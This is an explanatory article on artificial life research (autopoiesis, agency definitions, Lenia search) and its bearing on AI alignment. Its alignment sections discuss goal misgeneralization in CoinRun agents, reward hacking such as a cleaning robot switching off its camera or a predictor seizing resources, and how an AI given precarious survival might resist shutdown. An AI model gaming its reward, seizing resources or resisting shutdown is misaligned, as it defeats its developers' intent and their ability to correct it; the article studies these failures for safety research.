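# Artificial Life Research on Agency and Open-Endedness, and What It Offers AI Alignment

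## Artificial life, alignment and where the two fields have met

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life by building systems that behave in lifelike ways, in a computer, a robot or a dish of chemicals, whereas biologists mostly take organisms apart to see how they work. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The two fields grew up largely apart, but they share an interest in systems that people set going and that come to act as if they had goals nobody wrote down. Many ALife researchers have hoped for this result, while alignment researchers mostly fear it.

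### What artificial life studies

The field's programme goes back to its first workshop, held at Los Alamos in 1987. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Christopher Langton quotes his introduction to the workshop's proceedings. He argued there that biologists have only one example of life, a poor basis for a general theory, because every organism they have studied shares the same carbon chemistry and line of descent. They therefore cannot tell which features all life must have and which are accidents of its history on Earth. Since they were unlikely to find other forms of life to study, Langton proposed making some and placing known life within the wider range of "life-as-it-could-be".

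Researchers pursue artificial life in three media, which Bedau labels soft, hard and wet in *Artificial life* (2003). Soft ALife is software, hard ALife is hardware (chiefly robots), and wet ALife is biochemistry, where the most prized result would be a cell assembled from non-living material. Farmer and Belin pointed out early, in *Artificial Life* (1990), that software is attractive because the researcher has complete knowledge of an organism inside a computer and can alter both the organism and the universe it lives in.

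The oldest soft model is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each take one of a few states. All the cells change at once by the same rule, which depends only on a cell's neighbours. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern that builds a copy of itself on a grid with 29 possible states per cell. Langton explains in *Artificial Life* that the pattern carries a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as data to copy into it. Living cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways.

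Most ALife models keep von Neumann's bottom-up method, in which the researcher writes rules for the parts, leaves out any central controller, and watches what the whole does. Langton contrasted this with the AI of the time, which aimed to solve problems, whereas ALife studies the continuing behaviour itself. He also concluded that the only way to find out what some machines will do is to run them, a lesson that developers of large neural networks will recognise.

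*From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an evolutionary tradition within ALife from an ecological one. Researchers in the evolutionary tradition look for multiplication, variation and heredity. Those in the ecological tradition study how an individual maintains itself against disturbance. Their central idea is autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces its own parts and boundary. The difference matters for explaining where goals come from. A creature may act as if it had a purpose because its ancestors out-reproduced their rivals, or because it would fall apart if it stopped acting.

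### A learned goal that nobody intended

Alignment is easiest to understand through a small example of failure, which takes a few terms to explain. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numbers in return. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

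In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. These are usually set by gradient descent. The training program measures an error *L* and works out, for each weight *w*, how steeply *L* would rise or fall if *w* grew slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. It repeats this, often millions of times. When the aim is more reward, each step goes in the direction that raises the reward. The procedure never writes a goal into the network. It favours weights that did better in the situations that came up during training, regardless of what those weights would do elsewhere.

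*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

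Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. They write *R* for the intended objective (get the coin) and *R′* for the behavioural objective, the one the agent appears to optimise (go right). Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path *τ*. One treats the system as an agent and averages over the reward functions it might be pursuing, P(*τ* | agent) = Σ η(*R*) · P(*τ* | *R*), where η(*R*) is the plausibility of each reward function beforehand. The other treats it as a device, a policy optimised for nothing, and averages over devices in the same way. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation still fits its paths better on average. In this definition, an observer infers the goal, and that inference can be uncertain.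 For example, "go to the tall wall" could also have explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour before further experiments favoured "go right".

The CoinRun designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent still went after something else. Because the reward function was correct, this case differs from specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this distinction, describing reward hacking as doing well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one.

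In this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how an agent can learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the two differ in only a few training levels. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the goals differ in a fraction *α* of levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most *α* on average. Training that only gets within *ε* of the best possible score can therefore still produce that policy when *α* is no larger than *ε*. They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret,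 meaning those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. An agent that ignores the coin will then soon meet levels where ignoring it loses reward. They prove that the idealised method prevents goal misgeneralization. In grid-world experiments, the practical versions did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The proof assumes that developers can train the agent in situations where the goals differ and that the reward is correct in those situations, and both conditions are easier to meet in a video game than for a system acting in the real world, where neither is easy.

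### Where a goal comes from, and what holds it

The example separates an outer process (search, selection or training) from the inner system it shapes. In CoinRun, the outer process was training that rewarded collecting coins, and the inner system was an agent that learned to run to the right.

Biological evolution is an outer process too, and its measure is fitness, the number of descendants a variant leaves compared with others. Many ALife experiments use a deliberate version of evolution, the genetic algorithm. In Bedau's example, the algorithm searches for a short route between two cities. It generates random itineraries, scores each by one divided by its total length, discards low scorers and replaces them with altered or recombined copies of high scorers. Unlike natural evolution, this algorithm has a fitness function that a programmer wrote down. In nature, selection can shape an organism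 that doesn't represent its fitness anywhere. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with evolution themselves, noting that people care about food and love more than about maximising their number of descendants. Food and love are proxies for fitness, and they are easier to learn from because people encounter them far more often than they gain descendants.

Another of their games shows how a means can become an end. Agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and collecting them took extra time. Survival interests both fields because staying in operation is useful for almost any task and so could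 become an end in the same way.

When a system seems to have a goal, then, we need to establish where the goal came from and who or what holds it. The designer may hold it, as CoinRun's designers held the goal of reaching the coin. It may be a score in the outer process, or a disposition of the inner system that persists when the surroundings change. Or it may be only an observer's convenient summary of what the system does. Even in CoinRun the answer is complicated, because two parts of the agent's network had learned different proxies. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned a direction, while the critic, which estimated future reward, had learned a location.

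Langton had made a similar argument long before. He argued that a machine gets its purpose from the person who assembles it, while an organism that grows and divides has a purpose of its own. He thought that people could build machines that reproduce, and that evolution would then give those machines purposes that no builder had put there. Langton would count this as a success for the field because it would bring new "natural" life into the world, whereas an alignment researcher would see it as the kind of accident to prevent.

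### Meetings between the fields

Some ALife researchers saw the danger from the start. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years, thought they could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity", and wanted researchers to learn to guide and control them. They pointed to computer viruses, which already spread by floppy disk. In the autumn of 1988, one had spread across a computer network and brought machines at many major universities to a standstill. They worried less about research programs, because the evolving programs in a simulation called VENUS ran in a specialised computer environment and could not get into the operating system. They wrote that all responsible ALife researchers contained their programs in the same way.

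Organised contact with alignment research came much later, and much of it happened in Japan. In March 2023 Manuel Baltieri, a co-organiser of that summer's ALIFE, the field's main conference, spoke at the Japan AI Alignment Conference. In *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)*, Baltieri (2023) suggested that the two fields share an interest in systems that model their world and in systems that have goals. He sorted formal theories of agency by whether they rest on prediction, on causation or on the relation between a system and its environment. His own theory dealt with when a controller must contain a model of its surroundings, and he listed "include goals" as a next step.

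At ALIFE 2023, held in Sapporo in July, Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley of the University of Sussex and Rory Greig of DeepMind ran a special session called "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency". They invited papers from AI safety researchers who would not normally have considered the conference. A workshop on 28 July, "Values in the machine", was to introduce alignment to the ALife audience. AI Safety 東京's *ALIFE 2023* (2023), a notice from a Tokyo discussion group, names the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the ALife researcher Daniel Polani as invited speakers. Wentworth's talk lasted about twenty minutes and openly tried to recruit ALife people, offering research hooks to interest them in the questions about agency that matter for alignment.

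It is hard to say how much effect the pitch had. In *Controlling creations*, Dardaman (2023), a consultant who sat on the closing panel, complains that the researchers around her were working to give their creations agency and autonomy while "not talking much about ensuring they don't break badly". This is one visitor's impression, but she formed it at the conference that hosted the alignment workshop.

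Sessions at the ALIFE conference in Kyoto in October 2025 addressed related questions under other names. ALIFE 2025's *Mortal Agents in ALIFE* (2025) announced a workshop on artificial agents with bodies and finite lifespans. CLEA, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, ran another on how goal-directed systems emerge in the major transitions of evolution. The organisers of a special session, described in Kyoto University's *Alife's Co-adventures with Human* (2025), came closest to disagreeing with alignment as many developers practise it. They objected to the one-sided arrangement in which humans give orders and machines follow, because they said it leaves the machine lifeless and without autonomy.

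By 2026 language models had changed what artificial life researchers were discussing. Nisioti and colleagues had counted only one paper on them at the 2023 ALIFE conference. ALIFE 2026, in Waterloo, Canada, announced a workshop with "safety, and security in ecologies of autonomous agents" in its title, and another, "Agent Ethology", on observing AI agents on the open internet as field biologists observe animals. The "Agent Ethology" organisers explicitly invited AI safety researchers. The draft timetable, *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026), listed both workshops for 20 August.

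### Research groups in Japan

Several of the groups closest to these questions work in Japan. At the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit studies how minds depend on bodies and surroundings. OIST's *ECSU* (2025) lists talks on the limits of viability and on self-organising networks at its Kyoto workshop. Takashi Ikegami's laboratory at the University of Tokyo builds lifelike systems in software and robots, and Alternative Machine, a company with roots in that laboratory, does similar work as both research and art. At Kyoto University, Naoto Yoshida studies agents that learn by keeping their internal variables within bounds. Araya, a Tokyo company where Baltieri has worked, combines brain technology with theories of agency. The Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI), also in Tokyo, studies the origins of life, and Nathaniel Virgo studied there what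 makes a physical system count as an agent. Cross Labs, which ALIFE 2026 lists as the affiliation of Olaf Witkowski and Alyssa Adams, looks for principles common to living and artificial intelligence. Reiji Suzuki's group at Nagoya University simulates the evolution of social behaviour, recently with language models. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, applies evolutionary and open-ended search to large AI models. The groups overlap a good deal. In the ALIFE 2026 timetable, for example, Ikegami shares one paper with Atsushi Masumori on self-growing cellular automata and another with Yujin Tang on simulating societies of language-model agents.

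## A simulated cell that makes its own boundary

The ecological tradition in artificial life, which studies how an individual maintains itself, goes back to a small computer model from 1974, thirteen years before the Los Alamos workshop. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built it with their colleague Ricardo Uribe to find out what makes a living thing a single whole. Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, sorts most scientific answers to what life is into lists of ingredients and lists of typical features, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, looked instead for an organisation, a pattern of relations that many different materials could realise. They deliberately left out reproduction, because a unit must exist before it can be reproduced.

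They called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which take part in those same processes and make the network a distinct thing in the space where it exists. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions make molecules that keep the reactions going, and some of these molecules form the membrane that holds the cell together.

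The opposite is an allopoietic system, which produces something other than itself. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which makes cars and not more factories, and counts most traditional computing as allopoietic too. Varela and his co-authors gave a less obvious example, the ribosome, which builds proteins in a cell. Ribosomes help make some of the components of other ribosomes, but a ribosome does not assemble itself.

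### How the model works

The model is a flat grid with three kinds of particle. Most squares hold substrate, the raw material. One or more hold a catalyst, which turns substrate into links, and links can join into chains.

At the start of each time step, a randomly chosen neighbour moves into each empty square. Free links and catalysts then take random steps, pushing substrate out of their way. Next, if two adjoining squares beside a catalyst both hold substrate, the program replaces the pair with one link, which leaves a hole for more substrate to drift into. A catalyst can make only one link per step. Then every link has the same small chance of decaying, whether or not it belongs to a chain.

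When links meet they can bond, with at most two bonds each, so the chains never branch. Bond angles must be at least 90 degrees, and bonded links cannot move. A chain whose ends join becomes a membrane. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but catalysts and free links cannot.

*Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) follows one run based on the original algorithm. At the first step, the catalyst makes a single link. More links appear and begin to bond around the catalyst. At step 8 the angle rule keeps the top link from bonding with the one just below it, so the ring stays open. At step 16 a link decays, which allows the remaining links to bond again and close the ring around the catalyst, forming the membrane. Decay later breaks the membrane many times.

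The membrane can be repaired because it traps the catalyst and the links the catalyst makes. Substrate seeps in, the catalyst turns it into links, and these accumulate because they cannot get out. When a link in the membrane decays, a loose link is likely to drift into the gap and bond there.

This balance holds only within narrow limits. A closed ring with any room inside needs about ten links. If each link decays with probability *p* per step, a membrane of *n* links stays unbroken for a step with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.01, this probability is about 0.90 for ten links, so the ring breaks roughly once every ten steps, and about 0.82 for twenty. Larger membranes break more often, and random movement limits the speed of repair, so decay sets a maximum size for the cell. Varela and colleagues found that *p* had to be below about 0.01 for any viable structure to form.

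None of these rules refers to a membrane that needs protecting. The program contains no goal of keeping the cell closed and no measure of success, though someone watching the screen might say that the cell is trying to stay closed. The cell exists only while the processes run. If someone froze the simulation with the ring intact, the particles would keep their positions, but Varela and his co-authors would call the result a crystal, not an autopoietic unit.

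### A rule missing from the published account

In 1997 McMullin set out to rebuild the model and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results in the 1974 paper. Varela let him examine and publish some of the original FORTRAN IV code, which contained an interaction that no earlier description of the model had included. McMullin and Varela named it chain-based bond inhibition and reported that the self-maintaining cells required it.

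The rule is that two links cannot bond if either is next to a link that already has two bonds, as every link in an intact membrane has. *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (Von Kamp, 2002) explains that without this rule, the free links inside a cell tend to bond with one another. Bonded links cannot move, so the cell's spare links would be stuck away from the gap.

The discovery changes the explanation of where the cell's apparent goal came from. The program had no instruction to repair the membrane, but it did have a rule that keeps the repair material mobile, and self-maintenance failed without that rule. The programmer therefore contributed more than a reader of the original paper could have known. McMullin and Varela concluded that researchers should publish their complete software along with their results.

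Von Kamp went further and concluded that the original cells are not autopoietic at all. One difficulty is the catalyst, which the cell needs but never makes. The 1974 paper ends with a six-point test for autopoiesis, whose last point makes an exception for permanent components that help produce the others. Von Kamp finds this exception questionable because circular production is the core of the definition. It is also unclear whether a cell with a hole in its membrane is still autopoietic while it waits for repair. Von Kamp built an extended version in which cells divide, and considers those cells autopoietic.

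Other modellers have also simulated cells that do more than repair themselves. In 2000, Naoaki Ono and Takashi Ikegami published an abstract model of a cell that maintains and reproduces itself. *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023) describes a simulation in which particles that behave like soap molecules clump into curved sheets and then into closed bubbles. Bubbles that contain a catalyst take in raw material through the membrane and can grow, repair themselves and reproduce.

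### From self-production to agency

The 1974 cell continues to exist only if its membrane closes again after each break before the catalyst drifts away. But the cell does nothing different when the membrane breaks. The catalyst keeps following the same rule, and a spare link reaches the gap only by chance.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production alone cannot explain how things could get better or worse for a system, because the system either holds together or disintegrates. He proposed a further property, adaptivity, which is a system's capacity to tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and to counteract harmful changes before it reaches that limit. A bacterium that swims away from a poison while it is still healthy is adaptive in this sense.

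In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde criticized the usual definitions of agency for relying on terms that themselves need defining. A standard AI textbook, for example, defined an agent as anything one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which leaves open what perceiving and acting are. The paper proposed that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

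Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because a person groups them that way. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane. Barandiaran and his co-authors add that people often call robots agents only because someone has joined the parts together and judges how well the whole performs.

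Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its activity and does not merely undergo it. One might try to define this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. One might try statistical influence, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it are hard to tell apart once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore chose a weaker idea, that the agent at times changes the terms of its interaction with the world. They describe the system's state *S* and the environment's state *E* with a pair of symmetrical equations:

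d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Here *Q* stands for the conditions that govern the interaction. A further equation, Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), describes the asymmetry, where *p* is some part of *Q*. It holds only for certain periods, during which the system's own state changes the conditions. The diver's muscles move, the diver goes from solid ground into free fall, and different forces then dominate.

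Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor isn't an action, because the person has no norm by which the movement succeeds or fails. In simple living things, norms come from precariousness. An organism stops existing unless its own activity keeps it going, so some conditions are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer prefers. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) later described agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

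The 2009 paper applies the conditions to five cases:

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

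A thermostat makes a useful test, although it is not among the five. Suppose it turns a heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. It does best on asymmetry, because a change in its internal state alters how the heater and the room interact. It fails on individuality because a factory made its parts, nothing it does replaces them, and whether the heater counts as part of the system depends on who is describing it. It fails on normativity because the householder chose the temperature. If the room drops to 5 °C, the householder has a problem, but the thermostat stays intact.

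An engineer could give the thermostat a battery that drains in the cold, so it would have to heat the room to keep running. It would then have something at stake, in a limited sense, but it still wouldn't make or repair any part of itself, so it would fail the individuality condition. Language-model agents that must stay within a budget to keep operating face the same difficulty.

The 1974 cell instead lacks asymmetry, because it never changes how it interacts with its surroundings in response to its own condition. If its critics are wrong and it does produce itself, it has individuality and at least a simple norm, the closed membrane.

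### Protocells that move

The next step was to make the cell move. In *Shapes and Self-Movement in Protocell Systems* (2009), Keisuke Suzuki and Takashi Ikegami simulated very simple cell-like bodies, called protocells, that move themselves, and related their movement to their shape. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo linked movement to the cell's own chemistry.

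Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. Many bacteria swim in a straight line for a while, tumble, and set off in a new random direction. If they tumble less often when conditions are improving, they drift towards better places without a map. Since Julius Adler's work in the 1960s, biologists had mostly treated this behaviour as independent of metabolism. On that view, receptors detect a chemical and adjust the swimming whether or not the cell benefits from it. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, the cell's swimming depends on how well its metabolism is running.

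Egbert and colleagues built what they describe as the simplest protocell model that can do this. Its very simple metabolism was enough to produce chemotaxis of varying sophistication, and the model reproduced several behaviours that researchers had recently observed in bacteria.

This resembles the distinction between a goal and its proxy in CoinRun. A receptor for a particular sugar is useful because that sugar fed the cell's ancestors, but the cell will keep moving toward the sugar even where it does no good. A cell guided by its metabolism responds to the benefit itself, so it could in principle respond to a food or poison its ancestors never met.

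A goal that comes from a system's own needs, such as sustaining its metabolism, can still guide it badly. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) compared basic forms of both strategies in a model and found that each, on its own, failed to prolong survival in some situations. A simple switch was enough to combine them, and there is experimental evidence that real bacteria, including *E. coli*, have both.

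### Does present AI have goals of its own?

Many researchers in this tradition conclude that present AI has no goals of its own. They argue that a system has its own goals only if failure matters to the system itself, and that failure can matter only to something that must keep itself in existence. Today's AI systems don't do this. Engineers maintain the software, other people run the data centres, and a language model's weights can sit on a disk for years without any activity to preserve them. On this argument, any goals these systems serve are people's goals.

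Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, applies the argument to fears of a robot takeover. Harvey says that AI research has overwhelmingly produced tools with no agency or motivations of their own, and that any risk is therefore the fault of the human users, since "the robots could not care less".

But a system can pursue a goal competently and do harm whether or not the goal is its own. The CoinRun agent ran competently to the end of the level even though it had nothing at stake in getting there. A thermostat with its wires crossed will overheat a house without wanting to. Harvey can reasonably answer that whoever wired it is to blame, but assigning blame doesn't stop the house from overheating. Indifference may even be part of the danger. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* describes the usual worry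 as one about systems that don't treat the same things as relevant as people do, such as a machine that turns humans into paperclips because its task was to make more of them.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, agrees with Harvey about motivation but argues from physics to a much less comforting conclusion. In a living thing, random fluctuations at small scales help produce the whole organism's behavior. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that each transistor registers a clean 0 or 1. Its program would run just as well on any other hardware that kept the symbols distinct. Kiefer holds that real motivation requires "mortal computation", in which the information processing cannot be separated from the physical system that carries it out and ends when that system does. A homeostatic objective, which would make an AI system treat its own destruction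 as bad, does not meet this requirement, because a fixed program would still determine how the system pursued it.

Kiefer expects agents that lack real motivation to hack their rewards. A person addicted to a drug may have other reasons to give it up, but an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to do anything else. Kiefer expects the problem to grow, other things being equal, as agents become more capable. One example is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it registers no mess. Another is a powerful text predictor that learns to seize resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. Neither example requires the machine to have a goal of its own, so both support the reply to Harvey.

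Kiefer concedes that alignment research aims in practice to produce AI systems that are actually aligned, perhaps with less concern about whether the alignment is "deep". But Kiefer thinks ignoring depth is a mistake, because people might trust a system that only appears to be a coherent agent, and it might then behave differently in untested circumstances. Kiefer also doubts that such systems would become successful schemers. So people who deny that AI has goals of its own do not all agree that this makes it safe.

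Which systems the denial covers depends on what someone thinks it takes to have a goal of one's own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency is not restricted to living organisms, and they allow for norms that arise in self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life. Their definition excludes language models as engineers now build and run them, but it could include some future artificial system.

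*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that no purely computational process can have norms of its own, because what a computer is computing depends on how an observer interprets it. This premise would also count against the simulated cell that started the discussion. Von Kamp similarly accepts that the model's cells are not living systems, because their particles exist only as human observers interpret them. An ALife researcher who thinks that a simulated cell has norms of its own therefore cannot use this premise against AI.

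The absence of such goals implies the absence of danger only if a system with nothing at stake will not pursue an outcome persistently in new situations, or will give way when people try to stop it. Neither the 1974 model nor the 2009 definition supports this premise, since both concern where a norm comes from and not how reliably a norm supplied from outside the system can steer behaviour. The reply to Harvey holds only if the system's skills carry over to situations its developers did not foresee, it pursues an outcome people do not want, and people cannot stop it in time. CoinRun illustrates the first two conditions in a harmless setting, while the third depends on where and how people use the system. All three can be tested without first settling what life is.

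A system may still behave differently depending on whether its goal is its own or borrowed. An organism has a reason to stay alive even when it has no task, whereas an AI system with a borrowed goal would have reason to avoid shutdown only if staying on helped it reach that goal. Developers who made an AI system truly precarious, in the hope of giving it real values, might therefore also give it an interest in its own survival. Kiefer acknowledges this worry but thinks that people could address it, much as they pass on values to other people through education and culture. Kiefer also admits that even plankton would count as "deeply aligned" with humans on this account, because the account requires only that a system can value something. Agreement on particular values would take more, and Kiefer advises great caution about creating complex synthetic life at all.

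## Creatures found by search in Lenia

Varela and his co-authors wrote the chemistry of their cell by hand. Other researchers fix only the general form of a world's physical law and use a search to find a version in which creatures appear. Much of this work uses cellular automata, the kind of grid on which von Neumann designed his self-copying pattern.

### From the Game of Life to Lenia

In John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The cells themselves don't move, but the rule keeps re-creating the glider's shape in a new place.

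Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, made this world smooth. A cell's state can be any number from 0 to 1, its neighbourhood is a disc many cells wide, and time advances in small steps. The update rule is:

*A*ᵗ⁺ᐩ(*x*) = [*A*ᵗ(*x*) + Δ*t* · *G*(*u*)]₀¹, where *u* = (*K* ∗ *A*ᵗ)(*x*) and *t*+ is the time *t* + Δ*t*

*A*ᵗ(*x*) is the state of the cell at position *x* and time *t*. The kernel *K* is a set of weights, arranged in one or more rings around the cell and adding up to 1, so *u* is a weighted average of the states nearby. The growth function *G* turns that average into a number between −1 and 1. The time step Δ*t* sets how much of this growth the cell undergoes at once, and the brackets cut the result off at 0 and 1. A common choice of growth function is:

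*G*(*u*) = 2 · exp(−(*u* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1

*μ* is the neighbourhood average at which a cell grows fastest, and *σ* sets how far the average can differ from *μ* before the cell shrinks. A disc-shaped glider called *Orbium* exists at *μ* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.016, where a cell grows only if its neighbourhood average is between about 0.131 and 0.169. At a time step of 0.1, a cell with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 if the average is exactly 0.15, and falls to 0.4 if the average is 0.25. Cells die from both isolation and crowding, as in Conway's Game of Life, which is a special case of Lenia.

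Moving creatures depend on a narrow balance between death and expansion. *Looking for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2024) describes *Orbium* and its relatives as destroying matter behind them and recreating it in front. Chan nevertheless catalogued more than 400 species, many of them found with an interactive program in which a person alters a pattern or its settings and keeps the promising results. The selection criteria were survival, long-term stability, aesthetic appeal and novelty. Chan also tried automatic exploration but judged it ineffective without AI to recognise patterns. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (Chan, 2020) later added multiple kernels, as well as multiple channels, which are overlaid grids that affect one another.

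### A search for patterns that get past obstacles

Lenia gliders found by hand often disintegrate when they hit something. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues at Inria in Bordeaux, with Chan as a co-author, looked for sturdier ones in *Learning Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata* (2022) and its journal version, *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025). In the journal version, a system has sensorimotor agency if it forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual and behaves functionally in its surroundings. In Lenia, the functional behaviour was travelling through a field of obstacles.

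The researchers divided the world into two channels. One contained disc-shaped obstacles, with a fixed rule that destroys any matter touching them. In the other, the search could change the starting pattern and 130 numbers that shape ten update rules. A pattern has no sensors, so an obstacle can affect its behaviour only by deforming it.

The search starts with 40 random settings and records where the matter in each one ends up after 50 time steps. It then repeats the following cycle 120 times:

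1. Pick a target position, usually a little beyond those already reached.
2. Take from the records the settings that came closest to it.
3. Improve them by gradient descent, sometimes after a random mutation, with the obstacles in new places each time.
4. Test the result on 20 obstacle layouts and add it to the records.

Gradient descent lowers the squared difference between the final grid and a small disc of matter drawn at the target. The program can trace this error back through all 50 steps to the settings. This gives useful directions for changing the settings only if the pattern already overlaps the target, so the targets move away gradually, first across empty space and later among the obstacles. The search also needs its records of earlier attempts, because it often reaches the furthest position by building on settings first used for another target.

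When the researchers replaced gradient descent with random mutation, the matter mostly exploded or vanished. They got 110 moving patterns when they picked targets uniformly across the grid, compared with 486 from the full method.

Those 486 moving patterns came from 1,600 settings produced by ten separate runs. To count as a sensorimotor agent, a moving pattern also had to survive at least 95% of its trials in a 2,000-step obstacle test, and 261 did. Random search with the same number of simulations tried 117,000 settings and found 30 moving patterns, 20 of which were robust. The full method still depended on luck, since two of its ten runs produced 183 of the 261 agents and one produced none.

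### Disturbances the search never included

In a preprint of the same title, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) report survival rates under disturbances that the search did not include. The table compares the ten best patterns from each method, chosen from those that passed the basic test by how fast they moved among obstacles.

| Disturbance | Full search | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
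| 48 stationary obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| Very noisy starting pattern | 94% | 79% | 32% |
| Pattern shrunk to 15% of its size | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Strong noise in the cells during the run | 32% | 44% | 70% |
| Stronger noise in the cells | 3% | 18% | 56% |

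The methods differ most in how well their patterns survive moving obstacles. Training on stationary obstacles helped prepare the patterns for moving ones, since a version of the search without any obstacles produced faster patterns that were much easier to destroy. Under strong cell noise, the order reverses and the hand-found patterns do best, so the search did not make its creatures tougher in general. The comparison with Chan's patterns is also loose, because nobody knows how many settings people tried by hand, and Chan was not selecting for the ability to survive collisions.

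The patterns also behaved in ways that the search had never rewarded. Several had been trained alone but stayed separate when the researchers put copies of them in one grid, even though all the copies consist of identical cells. Some collisions between two patterns produced a third. The researchers could also add a new kind of matter that attracted a pattern, which let them steer it without changing its learned rules, though the addition sometimes made the pattern die or explode.

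### Where the goal is

Hamon and colleagues gave the search an explicit goal, which was to produce a compact blob of matter at a given position after 50 steps. The finished pattern does not contain this goal. The program stops calculating the error when the search ends, and the target position appears nowhere in the update rule. The pattern also has no controller separate from its body, since every cell applies the same rules. When the researchers erased part of one pattern, the rest regrew the missing piece and moved off in a different direction. The pattern gets around obstacles in the same way, by repairing the damage they do.

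The patterns' behaviour also differs from what the error measured. The error rewarded being in a certain place at step 50, but in the long tests the patterns were still travelling hundreds of steps later. Gradient descent had found rules that keep patterns moving, which is a good way to reach targets that keep getting further away. The CoinRun agent learned to run right in a similar way. In Lenia this wasn't a problem, because the researchers wanted moving patterns.

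The result means that a learning system can bring about an outcome robustly, in conditions its training never covered, without storing that outcome as an objective. Finding no objective inside a trained network therefore doesn't rule out that the network will push persistently towards some result.

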